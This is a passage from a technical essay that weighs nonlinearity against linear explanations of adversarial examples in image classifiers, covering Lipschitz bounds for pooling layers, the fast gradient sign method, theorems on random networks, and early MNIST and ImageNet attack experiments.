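Max-pooling could still be worse than average pooling, its usual replacement. When average pooling is applied to n values, the output changes by the sum of their changes divided by n. For a given ℓ2 length, that sum is largest when all the changes are equal, which makes it √n times the length. The constant is therefore √n/n = 1/√n, which Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2022) also prove in *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks*. For non-overlapping 2 × 2 windows, this is 1/2, compared with 1 for max-pooling.

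A window holding 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 has a maximum of 1.0 and a mean of 0.55. To lower the maximum by 0.2, an attacker has to bring every entry down to 0.8 or less. The smallest change that does this lowers the first entry by 0.2 and the second by 0.1, and has length √(0.04 + 0.01) ≈ 0.22. To lower the mean by 0.2, the attacker has to take 0.8 off the sum. The smallest change that does this lowers all four entries by 0.2 each, and has length √(4 × 0.04) = 0.4.

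| Effect on the output | Smallest ℓ2 change | Smallest max-norm change |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the maximum by 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Lower the maximum by 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Raise or lower the mean by 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

(The table lets values go below zero. If a ReLU just before the pooling layer prevents that, lowering the mean costs slightly more, about 0.42 in the ℓ2 norm and 0.25 in the max norm.)

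Raising the maximum requires the smallest change because the attacker only has to alter one entry. Lowering it is harder, since the second-largest entry soon becomes the maximum. If all four entries were equal, lowering the maximum would require exactly as large a change as lowering the mean by the same amount.

In the max norm, averaging has no advantage over max-pooling. If no entry moves by more than ε, neither the mean nor the maximum can move by more than ε, and shifting every entry by ε in the same direction moves both by exactly ε. Both operations therefore have a constant of 1. This holds even when pooling windows overlap, because copying a value to several outputs does not increase the largest change to any one of them. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that people typically care about the max norm for images. For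 a weight matrix, the max-norm constant is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding a single unit, which can grow with the number of inputs.

Average pooling has a smaller ℓ2 constant than max-pooling because it spreads its weight over several values, not because it is linear. Sub-sampling, which shrinks a feature map by keeping, say, every second value regardless of its size, is also linear. *Discrete Deep Feature Extraction* (2016) shows that its ℓ2 constant is at most 1, the same limit as for max-pooling without overlap.

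For AlexNet's overlapping windows, the same counting argument gives average pooling a constant of at most 2/3. Replacing all three max-pooling layers with average pooling would therefore reduce the product bound by a factor of (2 ÷ 2/3)³ = 27, but the network would not necessarily become any harder to fool.

### Why a large bound proves little

Szegedy and colleagues wrote that large bounds "do not automatically translate into existence of adversarial examples", but that small bounds guarantee there are none.

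How small a bound has to be depends on the class scores. Let δ be the gap between the highest score and the second highest. The shortest change to the scores that closes this gap lowers the first by δ/2 and raises the second by δ/2, and it has length δ/√2. Avant and Morgansen conclude that no change to the image of length ε can alter the answer as long as

εL < δ/√2.

With a gap of 10 and a constant of 793,000, the bound guarantees safety only against changes shorter than about 0.000009. The true safe distance may be far greater.

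The constant L is of little use without the gap between class scores. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten makes both L and every gap ten times larger, but no image changes class. Similarly, if average pooling halves the signals that reach the next layer, training can double that layer's weights. The lower constant of average pooling would therefore help only if it reduced the effect of an attack more than it reduced the differences between classes.

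The product bound is also loose, because it is reached only when the change each layer stretches most comes out in the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies horizontal changes by 10 and vertical ones by 0.1, and the next does the reverse. The product bound is 100, but the two layers together leave the length of every change the same.

Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. To see how far off the product could be, they trained small networks with two inputs, where a grid search comes close to the true value. With four layers, the product was 33 and the grid search gave 6.6; with ten layers, the figures were about 19,200 and 17.1.

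Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared the product with measurements on photographs, using only the convolutional part of a trained AlexNet. The product was 2,510, without any allowance for overlap. They then measured the local Lipschitz constant, the largest stretch that very small changes to a particular image can produce. Its highest value over 500 ImageNet photographs was 1.44.

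Even so, the network was easy to fool. Zou and colleagues moved each of 50 images along its most sensitive direction until AlexNet's classification changed. The changes needed had an ℓ2 length on the order of 1,000. A length of 1,000 is about two and a half brightness steps for each of an image's 154,587 values, which range from 0 to 255. Most of the random directions they tried did less damage at similar lengths. A network can therefore be vulnerable even when its convolutional layers amplify changes far less than their bounds allow.

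A low enough Lipschitz constant protects a network if the gaps between scores stay large. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, show that classifiers with strong Lipschitz-based guarantees exist, but that the usual ways of computing the constant have theoretical and practical limits. Avant and Morgansen tightened the bound by considering only inputs near a given image. For one CIFAR-10 image, this raised the guaranteed safe distance about elevenfold, to 0.0042. The shortest successful attack they found was still some 600 times longer, so the true safe distance lies somewhere between the two.

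### What a contractive layer can still do

A layer that never stretches a change can nevertheless make the whole network more sensitive, by preventing two large effects from cancelling. Let the first layer of a network with one input compute 10x and 10x − 1, and let the last layer subtract the second from the first. Without an activation function, the output is always 1, and nothing done to x affects it. With a ReLU in between, the output is

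max(0, 10x) − max(0, 10x − 1),

which rises with slope 10 from x = 0 to x = 0.1 and is flat elsewhere. The weights supply the factor of 10, but the ReLU makes it count, by letting one term through and blocking the other. Max-pooling can do the same, since the maximum of a number and zero is a ReLU.

In the trained networks that Zou and colleagues examined, the ReLUs seem to have reduced amplification. They fed random pairs of photographs through AlexNet and divided the distance between the two outputs by the distance between the two inputs. The largest ratio among a million pairs was 0.0073. When they removed the ReLUs, it rose to 0.091. In GoogLeNet, a deeper image classifier, it rose from 0.048 to 1,100. These ratios are for pairs of quite different photographs, not small changes to one photograph. The weights also came from training with the ReLUs in place, and a linear network trained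 from scratch would have different weights.

The Lipschitz constant limits how steep a function is, but not how suddenly its slope can change. The function max(x, −x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1, yet its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. A contractive max-pooling layer can therefore cause the sudden slope changes that the nonlinearity account requires.

Two layers with the same constant may also respond to different changes. In the earlier window of 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, alternately adding and subtracting 0.05 raises the maximum by the full 0.05 but leaves the mean unchanged. Average pooling cancels fine patterns like this one and lets a uniform shift through. Max-pooling lets through any change to the largest entry and ignores changes to the others unless one of them overtakes it. The two layers have the same worst case in the max norm, but more changes leave the mean untouched than a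 comparison of their constants suggests.

Finally, pooling affects what the network learns. During training, max-pooling passes the gradient back only to the entry it copied, whereas 2 × 2 average pooling passes a quarter of it to each entry. The filters in earlier layers therefore learn from different parts of each image and end up with different weights, which determine how much the network amplifies a change. A constant for the pooling layer alone doesn't measure this effect, so testing whether it makes a network easier to fool requires training networks with each kind of pooling and attacking them.

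## The argument that linear behaviour is enough

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a weighted sum, which is linear, responds strongly to small changes in its inputs if it has enough of them. The nonlinearity explanation works only if the function bends sharply close to ordinary images.

### Many small changes that add up

The argument starts from the precision of digital images. Most image files store each pixel's brightness in 8 bits and discard any difference below 1/255 of the full range. A classifier therefore should not change its answer when every pixel moves by less than that, but a linear classifier may.

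A linear model with n inputs gives an image x the score w·x, the dot product of its weights and the pixel values: w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Adding a change η to the image gives

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η,

so the change shifts the score by w·η, whatever the image shows. If no pixel may move by more than ε, each term wᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The most effective change is therefore

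η = ε sign(w),

and it raises the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). If m is the mean absolute weight, this equals εmn. The budget ε stays the same however many pixels there are, but the effect grows with n.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. If a linear model's weights all have size 0.05, and an attacker changes every pixel by 0.25 so that each change pushes the score the same way, each pixel contributes 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 and together they shift the score by 9.8. If the attacker instead picks the sign of each 0.25 change at random, most contributions cancel, and the typical shift is only 0.0125 × √784 = 0.35, which is 28 times smaller.

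Suppose a two-class model gives a digit a score of 4, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 98%. The aligned change can lower the score to −5.8 and the probability to 0.3%, while a typical random change leaves the probability between about 97% and 99%. This explains, without assuming any hidden pockets, why Szegedy and colleagues could fool a network with changes much weaker than the random noise it withstood.

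Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to "accidental steganography". Steganography means hiding a message in an ordinary-looking picture. The model responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even if other patterns in the image are far stronger.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network's loss is not a weighted sum of the pixels, but close to a given image x one can approximate it by one. If J(x) is the loss and ∇J(x) the input gradient, then for a small change η

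J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇J(x).

The gradient now plays the part of the weights, so the same reasoning gives the most damaging change within a max-norm budget:

η = ε sign(∇J(x)).

This is the formula for FGSM. The attack takes little compute because backpropagation, the procedure that supplies gradients during training, computes ∇J(x) in a single pass.

For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the formula is exact. Let the label y be 1 or −1, let b be the bias, and let the loss be log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). This loss curves, but it always rises as y(w·x + b) falls, so the most damaging change is simply the one that lowers y(w·x) the most, namely η = −εy sign(w). The gradient of the loss is −yw times a positive number, so its sign gives exactly this change, however large ε is. The loss after the attack is

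log(1 + exp(ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) − y(w·x + b))).

(The paper's formula also multiplies the ε term by y, which is correct only for y = 1.) On MNIST threes and sevens, the attack raised such a model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

With three or more classes, even a model without hidden layers loses this guarantee. The gradient is then a weighted sum of the classes' weight vectors, and the coefficients change as the image changes, so the signs of some of its components may flip. In a deep network, the gradient can also change because activation functions switch on or off. FGSM works there only to the extent that the gradient at x is still a reasonable approximation at x + η.

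Goodfellow and colleagues expected linear behaviour to be enough to make neural networks vulnerable, because designers choose nearly linear units to make training easier. Even sigmoid networks, they point out, are carefully tuned to stay mostly in the middle of the S-curve, where it is almost straight. They saw a conflict between designing models that are easy to train because they are linear and designing models that use nonlinear effects to resist attack.

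### Why the growth is √d, not d

The product εmn grows in proportion to n only if the weights stay the same size as inputs are added, and in practice they shrink. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) points out that designers usually start training with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs to a unit, to keep signals from growing or fading from layer to layer. With n inputs, the typical weight is then about 1/√n in size, so εmn is about ε√n.

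The difference is large for realistic images. The table shows how an aligned change with ε = 0.25 affects a single weighted sum.

| Image size | Inputs | Weights fixed at 0.05 | Random weights with variance 1/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 | 784 | 9.8 | 5.6 |
| 200 × 200 | 40,000 | 500 | 40 |

When the number of inputs grows 51-fold, the effect of an attack also grows 51-fold with fixed weights, but only about sevenfold with the usual random weights. In the last column, the score of the unaltered image stays about the same size, because the variance of the random weights is chosen to keep it constant. An attack's effect therefore still grows relative to the score as images get larger, but more slowly than in the original argument.

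Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then extended the result from one weighted sum to whole networks. To a first approximation, a max-norm attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and an ℓ2 attack of size ε raises it by ε times the gradient's ℓ2 length. To allow the same change per pixel in images of different sizes, the ℓ2 attack's ε must grow in proportion to √d, where d is the input dimension. With that scaling, the increase in loss under either attack grows as d times the typical size of a gradient entry. The entries would have to shrink at least as fast as 1/d to keep this increase from growing with image size.

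In a network with random weights, they shrink only as 1/√d, and one can see why by counting paths. Take a fully connected ReLU network with two hidden layers of h₁ and h₂ units. A given pixel reaches a given class score along h₁h₂ paths, and the gradient adds up the product of the three weights on every path whose ReLUs are both on. The standard starting variances for ReLU networks are 2/d, 2/h₁ and 2/h₂, and about a quarter of the paths are on. The variance of one gradient entry is therefore

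h₁h₂ × ¼ × (2/d)(2/h₁)(2/h₂) = 2/d.

The widths of the hidden layers cancel, and the width of another layer would cancel in the same way. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues generalize this result to feedforward ReLU networks, including convolutional ones, assuming that each ReLU is active half the time, independently of the weights. Before training, vulnerability therefore grows as √d almost regardless of architecture. The theorem doesn't cover residual networks, and average pooling, whose weights are fixed rather than random, reduces the gradients. The networks in the theorem have no max-pooling layers, so the effect doesn't require max-pooling.

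### Gradient size after training

The theorem's assumptions no longer hold once training changes the weights, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether its conclusions still hold. They trained many copies of one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using various forms and strengths of adversarial training or a penalty on the input gradient, and attacked them with PGD. When they plotted each network's vulnerability against its average gradient size, the points fell close to a single curve, whichever training method they had used. Penalising the gradient at the training images, a defence based only on the linear approximation, protected against the iterative attack about as well as training on PGD examples did.

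In another experiment, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a similar network with the same number of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the sum of the absolute gradient entries still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability grew with it, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same. Stronger adversarial training weakened this growth and eventually removed it, but accuracy began to fall at about that point.

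Copied pixels carry no new information, so a network could average the copies and be no more vulnerable than before. The growth in vulnerability in this experiment therefore came from training and was not inevitable. As training went on, the gradients also became smaller on training images but larger on test images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that a network's gradients away from its training images may drift back towards what they were at the start of training.

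These experiments used small budgets, and a linear approximation is most accurate for small changes. The comparison of training methods used 0.5% of the brightness range, about a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The experiment with enlarged images used 0.08%, a fifth of one brightness step.

### Linear classifiers that resist attack

In a 2016 paper on tilted boundaries, Tanay and Griffin objected that a shift of 9.8 means little unless it is compared with the score it has to overturn. The ordinary score w·x also sums more terms when the image has more pixels. They argued that the shift and the score both grow in proportion to n, so their ratio stays constant.

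That depends on how the weights relate to the image. Suppose a 28 × 28 digit has 100 ink pixels with value 1, all other pixels are 0, and every weight has size 0.05. At 200 × 200 pixels, the same digit has about 5,100 ink pixels.

| | 28 × 28 | 200 × 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest shift with ε = 0.25 | 9.8 | 500 |
| Score if all weights under the ink have the same sign | 5 | 255 |
| Typical score if the signs under the ink are random | 0.5 | 3.6 |

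When the weights match the digit, the largest possible shift is about twice the score at both sizes. When the weights have random signs, it is about 20 times the score at the smaller size and 140 times at the larger. Tanay and Griffin's objection therefore holds for weights that follow the pattern in the data, while the √d result describes weights that are largely unrelated to that pattern.

They tested their version on threes and sevens from MNIST. They trained a linear support vector machine, which tries to leave a wide margin between its boundary and the training images, on the original digits and again on digits enlarged to 200 × 200. Both models had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took changes of ℓ2 length 4.6 for the original digits and 31 for the enlarged ones. Both come to about 0.16 per pixel, so the enlarged digits were no easier to attack even though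 they had 51 times as many pixels.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples, even though it has 10,000 inputs. Its images are 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is always random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The support vector machine learned weights close to zero on the left and equal weights on the right. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half past mid-grey, which changes 5,000 pixels by 0.5 each and makes the image look halfway between the classes to a person as well.

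This example shows that not every linear classifier with many inputs is vulnerable. That is consistent with the weaker claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that a linear model "can have adversarial examples" if its input has enough dimensions.

Tanay and Griffin also doubted that linear models on MNIST have the same problem as deep networks on photographs. The changes that fooled their digit classifier were plainly visible and resembled an average three minus an average seven, whereas the changes that fool GoogLeNet are nearly invisible and look like noise.

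### How the boundary tilts

Their own explanation concerns the angle of the classifier's boundary. The simplest sensible linear classifier assigns an image to the class whose average image is nearer. Its boundary crosses the line between the two averages at the midpoint and at a right angle. Another linear classifier's boundary may be tilted relative to this one. If it still passes near the midpoint, the angle of tilt measures how strong that classifier's adversarial examples are.

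A classifier's boundary can tilt a long way without affecting accuracy if the data hardly vary in the direction of the tilt. Suppose each image is a pair of numbers. The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the second number varies with a standard deviation of only 0.01. An upright boundary lies at a distance of 1 from each average. If it tilts by 84 degrees, the distance falls to 0.1, but an image whose first number is 1 ends up on the wrong side only if its second number is about ten standard deviations from zero, which practically never happens. The tilted classifier does as well on ordinary test images as the upright one, but an attacker can fool it with a tenth of the change.

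Such a tilt can come from overfitting. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with pure noise. When they made the support vector machine classify every training image correctly, including the noise, its boundary tilted by 97% of a right angle. Although the classifier was linear, the resulting adversarial changes were barely visible and looked like noise, much like those for GoogLeNet. When Tanay and Griffin let the machine misclassify some training images, the tilt was only 3% of a right angle. On MNIST, relaxing the regularisation also increased the tilt, from 5% to 92% of a right angle. Test error was lowest at a level of regularisation in between.

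They conjectured that adversarial examples for deep networks come from a nonlinear counterpart of this tilting, but ran no experiments on deep networks. Their remedy worked when the classifier operated directly on pixels, but after some standard preprocessing the boundary tilted almost completely, even at the level of regularisation that gave the best accuracy.

An exact result for linear classifiers combines the two positions. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, assume that a linear rule with weights w* determines the true labels and that a model has learned weights w. They count an attack as consistent only if it changes the model's answer without changing the true score. The attacker must then move at right angles to w*. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, such an attack exists exactly when

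ε‖w⊥‖ ≥ |w·x|,

where w⊥ is the part of w at right angles to w*. A model whose weights point in exactly the true direction has no such part, so no consistent attack can fool it. This is the situation in the black-and-white problem.

High dimension matters when w and w* are not perfectly aligned. Suppose the angle between them is about 26 degrees, and the inputs are Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction. For a budget of a tenth of the input's length, their formula gives a consistent attack on 78% of inputs when d = 784, and on practically all of them when d = 40,000. They also show that, in this setting, even the best possible estimator doesn't exactly recover the true direction when the number of training examples is a fixed multiple of d.

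Photographs are much more structured than this noise, and attacks succeeded less often when Vilucchio and colleagues added structure by concentrating the variance in a few directions. Models were more vulnerable if their misplaced weight lay in directions where the data vary little, as Tanay and Griffin had argued. The original argument therefore supports only a conditional claim, that a linear classifier with many inputs is vulnerable if enough of its weight points in directions that don't matter for the true label.

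### Theorems about networks with random weights

Random weights are an extreme case of poor alignment. If w points in a random direction in d dimensions, w·x is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d in size. Moving x straight towards the boundary by about ‖x‖/√d therefore changes the sign of the score. This distance is about 1/28 of ‖x‖ for an MNIST digit and about 1/390 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels.

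A series of papers has extended this from linear functions to networks. Most of the proofs have to show that the network behaves enough like a linear function over the distance the attacker needs. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, sketch the argument in an especially simple form. Let the network's output at x have size at most a, and let its gradient there have length at least C. Suppose also that the gradient changes by no more than C/3 anywhere within a distance of 2a/C. Its length then stays at or above 2C/3, and following it for the whole distance changes the output by at least

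(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3.

This exceeds a, so the output changes sign. The hard part is proving that the gradient changes so little.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) began the series with fully connected ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. It proved that for most random weights, an attacker who keeps following the gradient changes the sign of the network's output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The proof requires only that the gradient stays large along the way, so its direction can change.

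Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) showed in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one gradient step is enough to fool random two-layer networks over a wide range of widths. They scale the input to length √d, where d is the input dimension, so that the output and the length of the gradient are both about 1. For smooth activation functions, the curvature of the output with respect to the input is then only about 1/√d. The attacker needs a step of length about 1, over which the gradient hardly changes. The network can therefore be almost linear over the length of the attack even if it is highly nonlinear over distances comparable to √d.

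A ReLU network behaves similarly even though each unit has a sharp bend. In a network with 784 inputs, a step of length 1 in a typical direction changes the input to each hidden unit by about 0.04. Those hidden-unit inputs are about 1 in size, so only about one unit in a hundred crosses zero and switches on or off. Bubeck and colleagues describe their theorems as theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis.

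Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers, again by proving near-linearity. They also found that the result does not extend to random ReLU networks whose depth grows fast enough with the number of inputs. Such a network computes an almost constant function, so a small change to the input is unlikely to alter its answer, but the network is also useless as a classifier.

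The activation function itself need not be nearly linear. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, allow almost any nonconstant continuous function whose slope doesn't grow too fast. They also remove the limits on width. They prove that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, the only direction the attack uses, rather than in every direction around x. The network is nearly linear in that direction because it combines many random units, each of which the attack moves only slightly. In these networks, a more strongly curved activation function would not by itself prevent attacks.

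The scale of the inputs can matter, though. Montanari and Wu give the example of a unit that stays at zero until its input exceeds 1. If the image is so faint that every unit's input is far below 1, a small change to the image does not affect the output. Goodfellow and colleagues report that switching to RBF networks, whose units respond only near a stored point, can also reduce vulnerability.

### Convolutional networks and a proof without linearity

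Image classifiers are mostly convolutional, and their filters reuse the same weights at every position, which makes the proofs harder. The proof in Daniely (2025), *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, does not rely on near-linearity.

The proof uses symmetry. Because the first layer is random, rotating the input does not change the probability of any output. If all activation functions are odd, meaning that σ(−x) = −σ(x), flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output. The network's output is then positive on half of all rotated versions of an image and negative on the other half. In many dimensions, nearly every rotated version lies close to any set that contains half of them. An image on the positive side therefore almost always has a negative one nearby, whatever the shape of the boundary. This argument holds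 for odd activations at any depth and width, and Daniely also proves a version for ReLU networks of fixed depth.

Near-linearity is therefore not necessary for adversarial examples to exist in a random network. But Daniely's proof does not show how to find them, whereas near-linearity explains why a single gradient step succeeds. Daniely and Mehalel prove that one gradient step of about ‖x‖/√d is enough in convolutional networks of fixed depth. Their proof covers smooth versions of the ReLU but not the ReLU itself. The convolutional ReLU theorem and the one-step theorem also assume that the number of channels at each position grows with the size of the image, but a colour photograph always has three.

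### From random to trained networks

Goodfellow and colleagues say in their introduction that linear behaviour in many dimensions is sufficient for adversarial examples, and make the stronger claim in their abstract that it is the "primary cause" of neural networks' vulnerability to them. The theorems support a version of the weaker claim for untrained networks. An untrained network's output has no meaning, so changing its sign doesn't produce a mistake in the ordinary sense. Training is supposed to align the weights with the data, and that alignment can make a linear classifier resistant to adversarial examples.

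Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear when training starts from random weights. Some theorems cover trained networks, but only in narrow cases. One that Montanari and Wu describe applies to two-layer ReLU networks that classify every training example correctly, and only if there are at most about √d training examples, where d is the number of input dimensions. For MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, the limit is about 28 images.

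In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham used ordinary training to teach networks of two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones. They scaled every image to length 28, so that ‖x‖/√d equals 1. For most of the 1,000 images they attacked, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units. The trained networks were therefore about as vulnerable as the theory for random networks suggests. But the attack took many steps, so the distances don't show that the networks were nearly linear.

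The link that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found between gradients and vulnerability has a similar limit, because a steep function need not be linear. At zero, the functions 10x and sin(10x) both have a slope of 10. For a change of 0.01 they give 0.1 and 0.0998, but for a change of 0.3 they give 3 and 0.14. An experiment that uses only very small changes can therefore show that steep networks are easy to fool, but not that they remain linear over changes as large as those attackers normally use.

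Goodfellow and colleagues note that a linear model cannot be constant around each training image and still give different images different scores, whereas a network with enough hidden units can approximate such a function as closely as one likes. If a trained deep network is vulnerable because it is too linear, the cause is therefore the function that training finds rather than a limit on what the network can represent.

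## The attack experiments that favoured the linear account

In 2016, Tanay and Griffin described the linear account as "currently generally accepted", though they disputed it. The theorems about random networks did not exist yet, and the evidence was a handful of experiments on trained models, mostly on MNIST. Szegedy and colleagues had run some of them in 2013, before anyone proposed the linear account. Goodfellow and colleagues ran the rest for their 2015 paper.

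### Small models without pooling

Szegedy and colleagues reported results for six MNIST models. Three were softmax classifiers without hidden layers, which differed only in weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Two were sigmoid networks with two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units each. The sixth was a softmax classifier on top of an autoencoder, here a layer of 400 sigmoid units trained to reproduce its input. For each model, an iterative optimiser searched for the smallest changes that would reduce its accuracy on the training images to zero.

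| Model | Ordinary test error | Average distortion | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Sigmoid, 100 units per layer | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Sigmoid, 200 units per layer | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder and softmax | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

The sigmoid networks' hidden layers cut ordinary errors to about a fifth of those made by the linear model with the least weight decay, but hardly changed the distance to the nearest error, so the networks were about as easy to fool. If nonlinearity were the main cause, the linear models should have been much harder to fool. Two of them were somewhat harder to fool, but they were also the least accurate models in the table.

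None of the six models had max-pooling, so max-pooling is not necessary for adversarial examples. The models were also small, and a sigmoid network with two hidden layers is only mildly nonlinear. AlexNet is much deeper and uses max-pooling. Its average distortion over 64 photographs was 0.0065, about a tenth of the MNIST figures. That difference could support the nonlinearity account, but it also fits the linear account, on which the change needed per pixel should shrink as inputs are added. An AlexNet input has about 150,000 values, so the ℓ2 length of the change is about 2.5, within the range of the MNIST models. The images and tasks also differ too much for the comparison to show which account is right.

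### Examples that fool other models

Szegedy and colleagues then tested each model on the examples they had made for the others. The table gives the error rates of four of the models.

| Changes made for | Average distortion | Linear, decay 0.0001 | Sigmoid, 100 units | Sigmoid, 200 units | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, decay 0.0001 | 0.062 | 100% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, decay 0.01 | 0.10 | 87.1% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
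| Linear, decay 1 | 0.14 | 71.9% | 48.1% | 47.0% | 34.4% |
| Sigmoid, 100 units | 0.058 | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Sigmoid, 200 units | 0.065 | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.10 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

Image changes designed to fool a linear model, at a distortion of 0.10, also fooled the 100-unit sigmoid network on 35.9% of images, whereas random noise of the same strength fooled it on none. The sigmoid network must therefore be sensitive in some of the same directions as the linear model. This is probably the best support in the 2013 data for the linear account.

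Transfer was much weaker for smaller changes. For changes of size 0.062, examples made for a linear model fooled the same sigmoid network only 2% of the time. Some of the other figures need to be compared with the error rate on unaltered images. The linear model with the strongest weight decay, which the table leaves out as a target, misclassified 21.1% of the examples made for the 100-unit network. But it already misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training images, so this result shows no sign of transfer.

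In another experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images and trained networks on each. Examples made for one sigmoid network fooled a network of the same design, trained on the other half, 5.9% of the time, compared with its ordinary test error of 2.1%. When they enlarged each change from about 0.06 to 0.1 but kept its direction, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while noise of the same strength gave 2.7%. The error rate of a network with a different design, trained on the same half as the first, rose from 26.2% to 98%.

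This result fits poorly with Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion, in the same paper, that adversarial examples lie in fine pockets. If a change had only just landed an image in a tiny pocket, making the change much larger should usually carry the image out the other side. But the enlarged changes still fooled the original network every time, and they fooled the other networks far more often than the smaller changes had.

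### Success with a single step

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether the slope at an image, which FGSM uses for its single step, is enough to fool a trained network. They attacked several kinds of model, including networks of maxout units, which are piecewise linear. Goodfellow and colleagues obtained these results:

| Model | Dataset | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
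| Softmax, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The perturbation size, ε, for CIFAR-10 is not in ordinary brightness units, because preprocessing had rescaled the images to a standard deviation of about 0.5. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports fooling GoogLeNet on a photograph of a panda with ε = 0.007, a change too small to see. The paper cites the success of an attack requiring so little computation as evidence for the linear account.

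The results show that the gradient at an image is useful over the length of the step, but the network need not be linear over that whole length. Suppose the correct class leads by 5 points, and the lead initially falls by 40 points per unit of ε. For ε = 0.25, the linear forecast is a drop of 10 points. If the slope halves once ε passes 0.05, the actual drop is 0.05 × 40 + 0.20 × 20 = 6 points. The attack still succeeds, even though the forecast was much too large. A test of linearity would have to compare the predicted and actual drops, which an error rate doesn't measure.

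The MNIST perturbations were also large. Changing every pixel by 0.25 gives a distortion of 0.25, about four times what the iterative optimiser needed against the sigmoid networks. Even so, the maxout network classified 10.6% of the attacked digits correctly, compared with 0.1% for the softmax model, on which a single-step attack should work best.

In later comparisons, the one-step attack FGSM did worse than iterative attacks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), an iterative attack fooled an ImageNet classifier more than 99% of the time, while FGSM was the least successful method. Lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, call FGSM "often relatively ineffective" and discourage its use. A successful one-step attack can therefore show that a network has a gradient an attacker can use, but not how nonlinear the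 network is.

Goodfellow and colleagues also used FGSM for adversarial training. The maxout network's error under the attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the adversarially trained version was also larger, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240. Training with random noise of the same maximum size per pixel left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Since the adversarially trained network still had maxout units, vulnerability to this attack depends on a network's weights as well as on whether its units are piecewise linear.

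The 17.9% is only a lower bound on the network's vulnerability, because the test used the same one-step method as the training. Examples made for the original network fooled the new one slightly more often, 19.6% of the time. A direct attack should normally do better than a transferred one, so the difference may be a sign of mild gradient masking.

### Scores along the line of attack

Goodfellow and colleagues moved one image of a 4 forwards and backwards along the FGSM direction by steadily larger amounts, ε, and plotted the maxout network's ten class scores before the softmax. The scores were "conspicuously piecewise linear", and the wrong labels stayed the same over wide ranges of ε. In an article for KDnuggets, Goodfellow described a similar plot for a picture of a car, with the adversarial change scaled from −10 to 10. Those scores also behaved linearly far from the data.

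A maxout network's scores are piecewise linear by design, and the plot shows that the pieces are long. But the plot covers only one image, and it extends to inputs that no longer look like digits. Long straight pieces in that range are weak evidence of how often the slope changes within the perturbation size the attacker is allowed.

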